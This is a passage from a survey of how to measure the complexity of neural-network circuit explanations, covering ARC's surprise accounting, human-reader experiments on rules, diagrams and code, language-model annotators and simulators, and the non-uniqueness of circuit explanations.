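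- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and after that, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, which adds 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that halves at each of three layers to −0.125. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise.
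- **The other gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this for seven pairs adds 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
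| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, though a heuristic explanation needn't be. This explanation is as good as possible, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so there was no other structure to find. The pattern in the NOT gates (third row) is essential to the full explanation, but on its own it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, so someone who searched for structure one pattern at a time might well discard it.

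For a real network, nobody can check every input before looking for an explanation. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC suggested starting with a claim based on samples, for example that a model does something harmful less than one time in a million. One would find the best explanation of that claim, then use it to estimate how likely the harmful behaviour is. In the example, someone who knew only that the output was TRUE for at least 99 per cent of inputs would probably arrive at the same 23-bit explanation, which implies that the other inputs also give TRUE.

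### The choice of reference class

The number of bits in a coincidence depends on the set of alternatives, or reference class, used to measure it. ARC counted 1 bit for the OR gate because it assumed that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate instead, the final gate and each of the seven matching pairs would take 2 bits, and the full explanation would rise from 23 bits to 31 even though the circuit was the same. This difference matters little when the alternative is 107 bits, but it could change the ranking of two explanations with similar totals.

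When a reader raised this point, ARC agreed the choice was somewhat arbitrary and said the core issue remained unresolved. ARC wants to allow several reference classes in one explanation, perhaps including subjective ones. It also accepts that much of its accounting is still informal.

The rules for heuristic estimates are also unsettled. ARC has tried to formalize the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it has already considered. One candidate definition required the errors to average to zero over a range of similar problems, but it ran into obstacles even in simple cases, such as estimating the average product of correlated random variables. ARC rejected it and left the right definition open. ARC also says the programme needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, instead of the uniformly random bits used in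 the worked example.

According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC has focused since 2025 on the narrower problem of estimating properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling does. This makes the comparison with brute force more practical, because an explanation passes only if it gives a better estimate for the same amount of computation. Such estimates would be most useful for very rare events, since a million samples will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a billion. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments of this kind on transformers with one to four layers.

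Critics doubt that the search for explanations will work on larger models. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that the search would have to cover hidden misbehaviour, which may not affect a model's measured performance, without using up its capacity on countless irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to ARC later commented there that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director makes finding mechanistic explanations the main focus of the next six months and calls the plan "an ambitious bet".

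## Effort measured in people and in AI readers

Researchers can compute most of the measures so far without asking anyone to read the explanation, but they have to test readers to find out which measures predict effort. The experiments below gave people simpler material than circuits, such as lists of rules, price formulas, network diagrams and computer code, so their results apply to circuits only by analogy.

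### What to measure in a reader

Experiments on readers usually record one or more of five quantities:

- response time, the number of seconds a reader needs to answer a question
- simulatability, or how well a reader given the explanation can predict what the model will do
- detection of the model's mistakes
- self-rated difficulty
- physiological load, meaning bodily signs of mental effort such as wider pupils or changes in brain activity

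If the model outputs a number m and the reader guesses u, the simulation error is |m − u|. If the model chooses between options, simulatability is the share of choices the reader predicts correctly. A reader may also guess well without any help, so the quantity that reflects the explanation is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Anyone who knows Python can predict nearly every closing quote without seeing the string-closing circuit, so even a very clear explanation of it would barely improve their predictions on ordinary prompts. An explanation of the nesting-depth circuit could help more, because the model fails to close long nested lists correctly, which a Python programmer wouldn't expect.

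### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied three properties of an explanation separately. They invented a system that recommends food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules, for example that a calm alien should get dairy or vegetables. Participants read some observations about one alien and then did one of three tasks:

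- In simulation, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules.
- In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted.
- In the counterfactual task, they worked out whether changing one observation would change the answer.

The team recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take an unusually long time over any answer. The table gives each change's estimated effect, in seconds, on response time for correct answers.

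| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, without names | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Readers needed as much time for a new concept as for five or six extra lines. Repetition had no significant effect. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only for food, but the p-values suggest that this should be medicine.

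These results support counting functional roles rather than nodes, since a new concept roughly corresponds to a new role, and a repeated term to another node with a familiar role. However, the comparison with lines is somewhat unfair because readers could skip most of the lines once they had found the relevant rule, but had to work through every new concept to answer the questions. The extra six seconds may therefore come partly from readers having to carry out more steps.

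More surprisingly, readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept appeared as a long clause inside a rule than when it had its own name and definition. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice, and every question concerned a new alien, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. A shared dictionary of roles involves the same trade-off, since it shortens the total description only after many explanations have used it.

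None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people probably responded to harder explanations by taking longer. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, a 2018 precursor to the study, found the same pattern. Participants mostly rated tasks as more difficult when they took longer to respond, though this may be because those who finished faster earned more per hour.

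The type of question affected difficulty at least as much as the explanation did. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took readers 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and readers got them right less often. Anyone scoring an explanation's difficulty therefore needs to specify what readers have to do with the explanation.

### Two visible numbers or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simulatability and the detection of mistakes in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Half of the participants who had a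 model saw these multipliers, and the rest saw only the prediction.

The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every ordinary apartment in the test, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's multipliers predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight multipliers did worst, even worse than people who saw none. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

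This finding supports counting parts as a measure of complexity, at least when readers have to use all of them. Both versions are plain sums, so they have the same depth and interaction order and differ only in the number of terms. The finding also shows why experiments need a group that receives no explanation, because a long explanation can be worse than none.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on the number of concepts in an explanation. Participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts, and the largest group of them preferred fewer than 16.

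Seeing how the model worked didn't help people spot its mistakes. The model added $350,000 to its price estimate for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's multipliers corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted readers from the unusual layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

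Gao and colleagues were looking for failures when they used the nesting-depth explanation to predict two kinds of failure. A reader given the same diagram without that aim may well miss them. A good score on simulatability with ordinary inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on finding mistakes, or vice versa.

### Learning a rule from examples

The most direct psychological evidence for description length comes from experiments on learning. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked why people find some concepts much easier to learn than others. According to Chater (2000) in *The logic of human learning*, participants saw pictures of amoebas with two-valued features, such as the shape and size of the nucleus, and had to learn which amoebas belonged to a given species.

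A concept's Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest formula that picks out its members, usually counted as the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Take three possible rules for a species whose nuclei can be large or small, round or oval, and dark or light:

| Rule | Shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not" | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Large and round | L and R | 2 |
| Large or round, but not both | (L and not R) or (R and not L) | 4 |
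| An odd number of large, round and dark | Needs both cases of L, each with both cases of R and D | 10 |

Concepts with longer formulas were harder to learn in the experiments. The later review *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* concludes that ease of learning depends heavily on a concept's complexity. It also notes that most contemporary theories give simplicity little role and assume that people store examples.

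A rule's length again depends on the language it is written in. If "exactly one of" counts as a basic operation, the second rule mentions only two features and is as short as the first. Psychologists can at least investigate which operations people find basic. Based on a learning experiment, Charles Kemp (2009) proposes that people generalize over objects more readily than over features. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* compares many languages by the learning curves they predict, and finds that a rich set of operations matches how people learn better than a minimal set does.

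Researchers could make the choice of code less arbitrary by choosing the library of operations that best predicts how readers perform, then using it to measure program length or description length. They would still have to repeat this for readers who know transformers, since "attend to the previous token" may be a basic operation for those readers but not for a newcomer.

The amoeba experiments provide only limited evidence about circuits because participants had to discover the rule from examples, whereas a reader of a circuit explanation is told the rule. Chater also points out that the result covers only a restricted class of concepts and asks how far it would generalize.

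### Tracing paths through a diagram

Researchers often publish a circuit as a node-link diagram, which draws nodes as dots or boxes and edges as lines. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) surveyed 152 experiments in which people used such diagrams. Three quarters of the experiments used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and in most of those with larger graphs, people saw only part of the graph at a time. The most common sizes were round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100, which Yoghourdjian and colleagues take as a sign that researchers chose them arbitrarily. Only 87 experiments reported the number of edges.

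*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment to find the size at which diagrams stop being useful. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. The 42 graphs had between 25 and 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. Participants could answer "unsure".

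People were wrong or unsure more than half the time once graphs reached 100 nodes with two edges per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, they did no better than chance.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues combined accuracy, response time and self-rated difficulty into one hardness score for each graph, and then compared it with properties of the graph:

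| Predictors of hardness | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Number of edges | 70% |
| Number of nodes | 70% |
| Edges and length of the shortest path | 80% |
| Angles at which edges cross and length of the shortest path | 84% |

This is good evidence for edge and node counts as measures of how hard a diagram is to trace. Path length was a poor predictor alone but improved the prediction when added to the edge count or to measures of crossings. In an earlier study by Ware and colleagues, however, path length was the best predictor and the total number of crossings was of little use. The graphs in that study had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and participants answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly.

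Yoghourdjian and colleagues think that path length determines difficulty in small graphs because readers find the right path quickly, but that in large graphs readers have to examine many wrong paths first. If the same holds for circuits, depth would matter more for small published circuits, such as the string-closing circuit, and edge count would matter more for large attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues' graph for subject-verb agreement has about 100 edges per neuron, far outside the range in which people could trace paths.

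Edge crossings also make a graph harder to read. The same graph can have many crossings in one layout and few in another, so a better layout would remove part of the difficulty.

The experiment also shows a problem with measuring effort by time or physiology. On the densest graphs, response time increased with the number of nodes only when the researchers left out the "unsure" answers, which suggests that people had been giving up quickly on the hardest graphs. Pupil dilation and most of the brain measurements rose as graphs got harder and then fell, even without the "unsure" answers. A low reading can therefore mean that the graph was easy or that the reader had stopped trying, and only accuracy distinguishes the two.

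Finding a path is also a narrow test of understanding, since a reader can trace every edge of a circuit without working out what any node computes.

### Reading code

Software engineers have tried for decades to predict how hard code is to understand. Their results are relevant to program length as a measure of complexity, and most are discouraging. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, including the number of lines, with professional developers. Only one correlated even weakly (0.11) with the time developers took, though a reanalysis of the data that combined several measures found small effects.

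A measure called Cognitive Complexity does better. It adds a point for each break in a program's straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and further points for nesting, regardless of the number of lines. Three loops in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while three nested loops score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. They calculated how well the Cognitive Complexity score predicted each kind of outcome.

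| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 9 | 0.54 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 |

The correlation with time is fairly strong, although it ranged from −0.03 to 0.94 across experiments. The weak correlation with correct answers fits what Lage and colleagues found. Muñoz Barón and colleagues offer the same explanation, that people take longer over difficult code to get it right. The result for brain activity comes from only 12 pieces of code.

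Nesting resembles depth of composition, but it is also a kind of interaction, because a reader has to consider three nested conditions together to know whether a line inside them will run. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of structure matters, though it does support measures of structure over measures of length.

How well a complexity measure predicts difficulty also depends on the task. In exam answers from an introductory programming course, Kasto and colleagues found that nesting depth predicted how well students could work out a program's output by hand, but didn't significantly predict how well they could explain in plain English what the program did. Someone might likewise be able to calculate a circuit's output without being able to describe its algorithm, so a test of simulatability could miss part of what people mean by understanding.

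Some researchers doubt that any score computed from the code alone is enough. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that such a score stays the same for a given programmer at different times, although perceived complexity determines the mental load. *NRevisit* (2025) proposes measuring how often a programmer's eyes return to the same region of code, and reports an experiment with 35 programmers of varying skill. This measure gives a separate value for each reader, but someone has to read the code first.

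### How long circuits take researchers

The available figures for circuits are rough, and they measure the effort of the people who produced the explanations. Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each circuit, including the time to remove unnecessary nodes by hand and run experiments to check their descriptions. They deliberately chose three circuits that looked simple, so a typical circuit would probably take longer.

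They give the same rough figure for all three, even though they consider nesting depth more complex than string closing, so the figure can't be used to test any of the measures.

Patel and colleagues, citing work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, report that fully annotating an attribution graph takes one to two researcher-hours. That time covers grouping the features of a finished graph, which is only part of the work that Gao and colleagues did in a day. The two figures therefore don't show that attribution graphs are easier to understand than sparse circuits.

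Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment, and neither measures how long a newcomer would need to read the finished explanation. Reading it could take much less time, just as a student can follow in an hour a proof that may have taken a mathematician months to find.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can do some of this work far more cheaply. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write a description of each feature in an attribution graph and then sort the features into groups. To see whether the groups made sense, they used two tests, both with a language model as the reader:

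- In the feature test, the reader sees a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to find the one feature that belongs to the group.
- In the text test, it sees ten pieces of text and has to find the five that activate a feature in the group.

The wrong options are ungrouped features from the same graph. The researchers ran both tests on the 15 human-annotated graphs they also used to compare role counts.

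| Source of the groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The random groups are a useful control because they show that a language model can't write a convincing description for just any set of features. The results were similar with a different model as the judge.

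The higher scores on the feature test don't show that the automatic groups are better than the human ones. The language model formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and a reader taking the feature test does the same thing in reverse. People may also have grouped features by their position in the graph or by what they influence, which the descriptions don't mention. On the text test, which depends less on the wording of individual descriptions, the two sets of groups scored about the same.

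Patel and colleagues also tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, as the Dallas question requires recalling Texas. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. It missed relevant features in two of the other three, and the graph contained none in the third. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, so the groups had a causal role.

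Annotating a heavily pruned graph of about 80 features with a language model costs 3 to 6 cents. The team annotated 1,000 graphs this way for sentences from Wikipedia, which would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the cited rate of one to two hours per graph. A second language model picked ten for people to check, and two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model wrote "Fork" to continue a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North", although the sentence hadn't mentioned water.

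In this case, the number of tokens a language model processes is a limited measure of reading effort. It rises roughly in proportion to the number of features, but only because the method processes them in batches of 50. The model is also not given the graph's edges or each feature's layer, so the token count doesn't measure depth or interaction order. The model's success shows that a reader can name the parts, which is easier than explaining how they work together.

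### Language models that ignore the explanation

Predicting the model's behaviour is a stricter test, which researchers have also begun to give to language models. They hope a good explanation will help a language model, called the simulator, predict what another model does. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a simulator can often score well without the explanation.

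The study used models that classify text, for example by guessing a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations came in three types: lists of concepts the classifier uses, scores for the importance of each word, and written reasons. Each simulator read some example texts and the classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's answers on new texts.

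The researchers chose the new texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. On 100 texts, a simulator that always gives the correct answer would therefore match the classifier 50 times. Yet on several datasets, simulators agreed with the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time when they had only the task description and the class names. To match 70 answers out of 100, a simulator has to reproduce at least 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes. Perhaps some texts are misleading enough that both models make the same mistakes.

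Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four simulators, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The simulator scored 0.712 on average with either explanation.

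Poché and colleagues think the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. This fits their finding that explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. They caution that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations completely.

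One remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class 1", so that a simulator can't just give the true answer. It then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that consisted only of the name of the predicted class. This explanation contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it got the best score of any concept explanation because it revealed that Class 1 meant "surgeon".

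Both problems would affect circuit explanations. A human programmer or a language model that knows Python can close strings and lists without reading about a circuit. A node label such as "nested list close" may also reveal the answer to a reader who hasn't followed the mechanism. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the model's mistakes in the test, comparing every explanation with one that only leaks the answers, and using several simulators.

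### An experiment on circuits

The experiments above suggest how to test the measures on circuits directly. Researchers would mainly need a set of explanations that have the same number of nodes and edges but differ in depth, number of roles or description length. Such sets would be hard to find among trained networks, but researchers could write the algorithms themselves and compile them into transformers with Tracr.

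Depth can vary while the counts stay fixed. Suppose that an explanation has six steps, A to F, which each apply a rule to a number. The steps could have either of two arrangements:

- shallow: input → A → B → C → output, and input → D → E → F → output
- deep: input → A → B → C → D → E → F → output, with an extra edge from the input to F

Each arrangement has eight nodes, eight edges and one place where two values are added. The longest chain before the output has three steps in the first and six in the second.

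Changing the rules can vary both the number of roles and the description length. Either two different rules appear three times each, or all six rules are different. A rule such as "double the number" takes 20 bits to state, and a rule with exceptions takes 60.

| Different rules | Bits per rule | Bits for all the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 60 | 360 |

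Using both arrangements gives eight versions. The second and third rows have the same total length, apart from a few bits to specify which step uses which rule, but different numbers of roles, so comparing them separates the effect of roles from that of description length. If only edge count mattered, readers would do equally well on all eight versions.

Readers would study an explanation and then predict the output for inputs they hadn't seen. Prior knowledge doesn't help with arbitrary rules about numbers, an advantage they share with Lage and colleagues' aliens. With a time limit on each question, difficulty would lower accuracy, since readers couldn't compensate by taking longer.

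The experiment should also include some questions about what happens if a step always outputs zero. To predict an output from scratch, a reader has to apply six rules in both the shallow and deep versions. But if A changes, the reader has to recalculate only B and C in the shallow version, compared with all five later steps in the deep one. Depth may therefore matter mainly for questions about interventions, and an experiment with only ordinary prediction questions could miss its effect.

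Three control groups would help interpret the scores. One would see only example inputs and outputs, to provide the baseline for calculating the gain. Another would see the explanation with its rules assigned to the wrong steps, to check whether readers use the content. The third would see an explanation that leaks answers without describing any mechanism.

A study needs about 350 independent answers for each version to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy. A hundred readers answering four questions on each version would provide 400. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the study might need more people, but it would still be smaller than those of Lage or Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues.

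Researchers could give the same questions to several language models and check whether the versions that are hard for people are also hard for the models. A high average score wouldn't make the models good substitutes for people, because a model might apply six rules in a row without error, and so show no effect of depth, even if people struggle.

A second stage would use circuits from trained networks. Readers could study the string-closing and nesting-depth explanations, then predict the model's answers on a balanced set of successes and failures, including long lists and comments with unmatched brackets. The researchers would record beforehand how each measure ranks the circuits, using the weights estimated in the first stage. Two circuits are too few to choose between the measures, so this stage would need perhaps a dozen, each with an explanation detailed enough to predict the model's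 mistakes.

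## Cases on which the measures disagree

Two made-up behaviours are enough to show how far the measures can disagree.

**Lookup table.** A model has memorized which of 1,000 people uses each of 1,000 numbered lockers, and the assignments follow no pattern. Each answer takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the table takes about 10,000 bits, and no description is likely to be much shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such data incomprehensible because they contain no regularity that an explanation could use.

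**Parity.** A model reads eight bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Here are three explanations that give the right answer for every input:

- A list of true cases. Half of the 256 inputs are odd, so the list has 128 cases of eight literals each (a literal is a bit or its negation), or 1,024 in total. No case can leave out a bit, because flipping any bit changes the answer.
- A tree of XOR gates. Four gates combine the bits in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate gives the answer.
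- A loop, as in this program:

```
odd = 0
for bit in bits: odd = odd XOR bit
```

| Measure | Lookup table | Parity: list | Parity: tree | Parity: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,000 | 1,152 | 14 | 16 |
| Description length (bits) | 9,966 | 1,024 | 84 | 78 |
| Program length (names and constants it reads) | 1,001 | 1,024 | 8 | 4 |
| Functional roles | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of composition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
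| Interaction order | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Cases to check in a proof | 1,000 | 256 | 28 | 4 |
| Look-ups or gates for one answer | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The edge counts treat each locker as one edge and the loop as a chain of eight gates. The description lengths use 4 bits for the type of each gate in the tree and 8 for its two inputs, and 13 tokens of 6 bits each for the loop. A proof checks four input combinations at each of the tree's seven gates, but only four in total for the loop, provided the network reuses the same weights at every step. If each combination leaves one table entry free, the number of combinations checked is also the unexplained dimensionality. The last row is only a stand-in for reader effort, since nobody has tested readers on these explanations.

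Depth ranks the four explanations in the opposite order to description length, and the gap widens with more inputs. For 64 bits, the list would need 2⁶⁹ literals and the tree 63 gates, while the loop's program would stay the same but have a depth of 64.

Which explanation is best for a reader depends on how the reader is tested. With the explanation in front of them, readers could answer every question about any of the four, and the lookup table would probably be the fastest to use. If they had to answer from memory, they could still work out parity but would remember few of the lockers.

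### What the reader already knows

Parity has a long formula in "and", "or" and "not", and Feldman's participants found concepts with long formulas hard to learn from examples. But anyone who can count can apply the parity rule once someone states it.

Modular addition requires more of the reader. The network that adds numbers modulo 59 by placing them on circles has about four roles (place, average, double the angle, score the answers), and a program for it takes a few lines. One of those lines relies on the identity

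cos(m + d) + cos(m − d) = 2 cos m cos d

where m is half the sum of the two angles and d is half their difference. A reader who knows some trigonometry accepts this line at once. Someone who doesn't needs a derivation, and before that a definition of cosine. The explanation has the same roles and depth for both readers, but one of them has far more to learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, the kinds of explanation they find easy, and what they want to do. Someone who only wants to steer a model may accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

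This suggests that complexity belongs to the explanation and reader together. A score can still be reproducible if researchers state what they assume the reader knows. In *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two authors write description length as

|E|_B

which is the number of bits needed to state explanation E given background theory B. If B includes trigonometry, the identity takes a few bits. If it doesn't, the derivation counts towards E. Two readers with the same background may still differ in working memory or patience, so this handles differences in knowledge but not all differences in effort.

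### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes the Explanatory Virtues Framework for choosing between competing explanations. It draws on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science: the Bayesian account, those of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and the nomological account, in which explanations appeal to general laws. A virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, so simplicity matters in this framework as a sign of truth rather than because it makes an explanation easier to read.

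The framework distinguishes three kinds of simplicity:

- **Parsimony** is the number of entities the explanation posits.
- **Conciseness** is its description length, |E|_B.
- **K-complexity** is its Kolmogorov complexity.

Written length and K-complexity disagree on the list of true cases for parity. The list takes 1,024 bits to write out, but a short program can print it, so its K-complexity is close to that of the loop. The list is therefore simple by K-complexity, even though a reader would have to go through 128 cases to find the pattern. A typical locker table is long by both measures because no short program can print it.

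Simplicity also enters into another virtue, being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes only make it worse, or more exactly if it is at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability it gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose we measure both terms in bits and delete one locker from the table. The table gets 9.97 bits shorter, but the reader now has to guess among 1,000 people, which lowers the log-probability by the same 9.97 bits. The score doesn't change, so the table is easy to vary. Changing one XOR gate in the parity tree to OR makes some answers wrong. The explanation gives the true answers on those inputs a probability of zero, and its score falls without limit. This criterion separates the two cases much better than roles or depth do.

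Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods on a three-level scale. For simplicity, a method gets the top mark if it uses conciseness or K-complexity, the middle mark if it uses a weaker form such as parsimony, and the lowest if it ignores simplicity. Their assessments of the four methods differ considerably:

- **Circuit analysis** gets the middle mark for simplicity. It does well on accuracy and causal detail, but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time.
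- **Sparse autoencoders** usually rely on sparsity, a form of parsimony, though the description-length version uses conciseness. Researchers can keep widening the dictionary without a clear justification, and some features barely affect the model's output, so the explanations may be easy to vary.
- **Clustering**, which groups similar inputs or activations, can be as simple as one likes if one reduces the number of clusters. But it doesn't describe a causal mechanism.
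- **Compact proofs** are the most promising of the four in the authors' view, since they target accuracy and simplicity directly.

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the rating for circuits follows partly from the rubric, which ranks counting entities below counting bits. The ratings don't show whether people find explanations from higher-rated methods easier to understand.

### One score or several

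*Evaluating Explanations* argues for agreeing on one concept of simplicity. Researchers could then plot any two explanations on the same graph of accuracy against simplicity and see whether one is both more accurate and simpler. A single score also stops people from choosing whichever measure favours their own method, and an automatic search needs one number to minimize.

The measures record different things, and combining them into one score requires weights that nobody has estimated, which is the reason to report several scores. Suppose the score is the description length in bits plus w for each level of depth. The parity tree scores 84 + 3w and the loop 78 + 8w, so the tree is simpler only if w is more than 1.2, and nothing in the two explanations determines w.

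Some comparisons hardly depend on the weight. The list scores 1,024 + 2w, so the tree ranks as simpler unless one level of depth counts for more than 940 bits. Reporting several measures shows which rankings hardly depend on the weights and which do. Until experiments on readers supply the weights, this seems better than reporting a single score, although a team running a search will have to choose a provisional score and publish it.

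The choice of measure also depends on the purpose. Proof length is the natural measure for someone who wants a guarantee, while the number of roles may be more useful to someone who wants to edit one function of the network.

### Many explanations of one network

If each behaviour had only one correct explanation, researchers would need a complexity measure to describe that explanation but not to choose it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correct explanations are unique on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, the parity of two bits, and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

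In the first of two searches, they started from the network, ran every possible circuit on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, consistent with its activity. The circuits averaged about 536 such readings, for a total of 45,543.

Starting from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, they looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each placement with paired interventions on the network and the algorithm, as in causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements.

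The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. The larger networks probably had even more explanations, since the team skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

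Some of this variety comes from requiring every neuron to be either on or off. In an example from the paper's appendix, one neuron's activity falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. A cut-off of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate (on unless both inputs are 1), and a cut-off of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate (on only if both are 0). Describing the neuron's graded response would replace both readings, but the choice between different algorithms and locations would remain.

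Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity "cannot single out one explanation" in their experiments. The appendix example shows how far it can get. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network perfectly under intervention. Counting AND and OR gates as often as they appear, and treating NOT as free, gives these scores:

| Formula | Gates | Depth | Placements in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
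| not (A and B), and (A or B) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The second formula, and (A or B) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B) or not (A or B)] | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Gate count and depth both favour the two shorter formulas, which are the same algorithm with some signals inverted. Simplicity is therefore enough to select an algorithm here, but not its location, because either of two neurons can hold "A or B" and the two placements are equally simple. The shorter formulas, unlike the longer ones, assign no gate to the second hidden layer, so they may be simpler partly because they describe less of the network.

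Simplicity is less useful for choosing between explanations when the measures conflict. For eight-bit parity, the tree has less depth but the loop is a shorter program. An experiment is a better way to decide between them. After five steps, the loop has computed the parity of the first five bits, which no gate in the tree computes. Researchers can look for that signal in the network and change it to see whether the output changes too. The XOR results show that such tests may still leave several candidates. It makes sense to use simplicity as a tie-breaker only in that case, with a measure chosen in advance.

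Méloux and colleagues point out that it may also be fine to accept several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness matters, the team suggests stricter tests that account for every state of the network, including the parts that an explanation leaves out.

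### Lowering a score without simplifying anything

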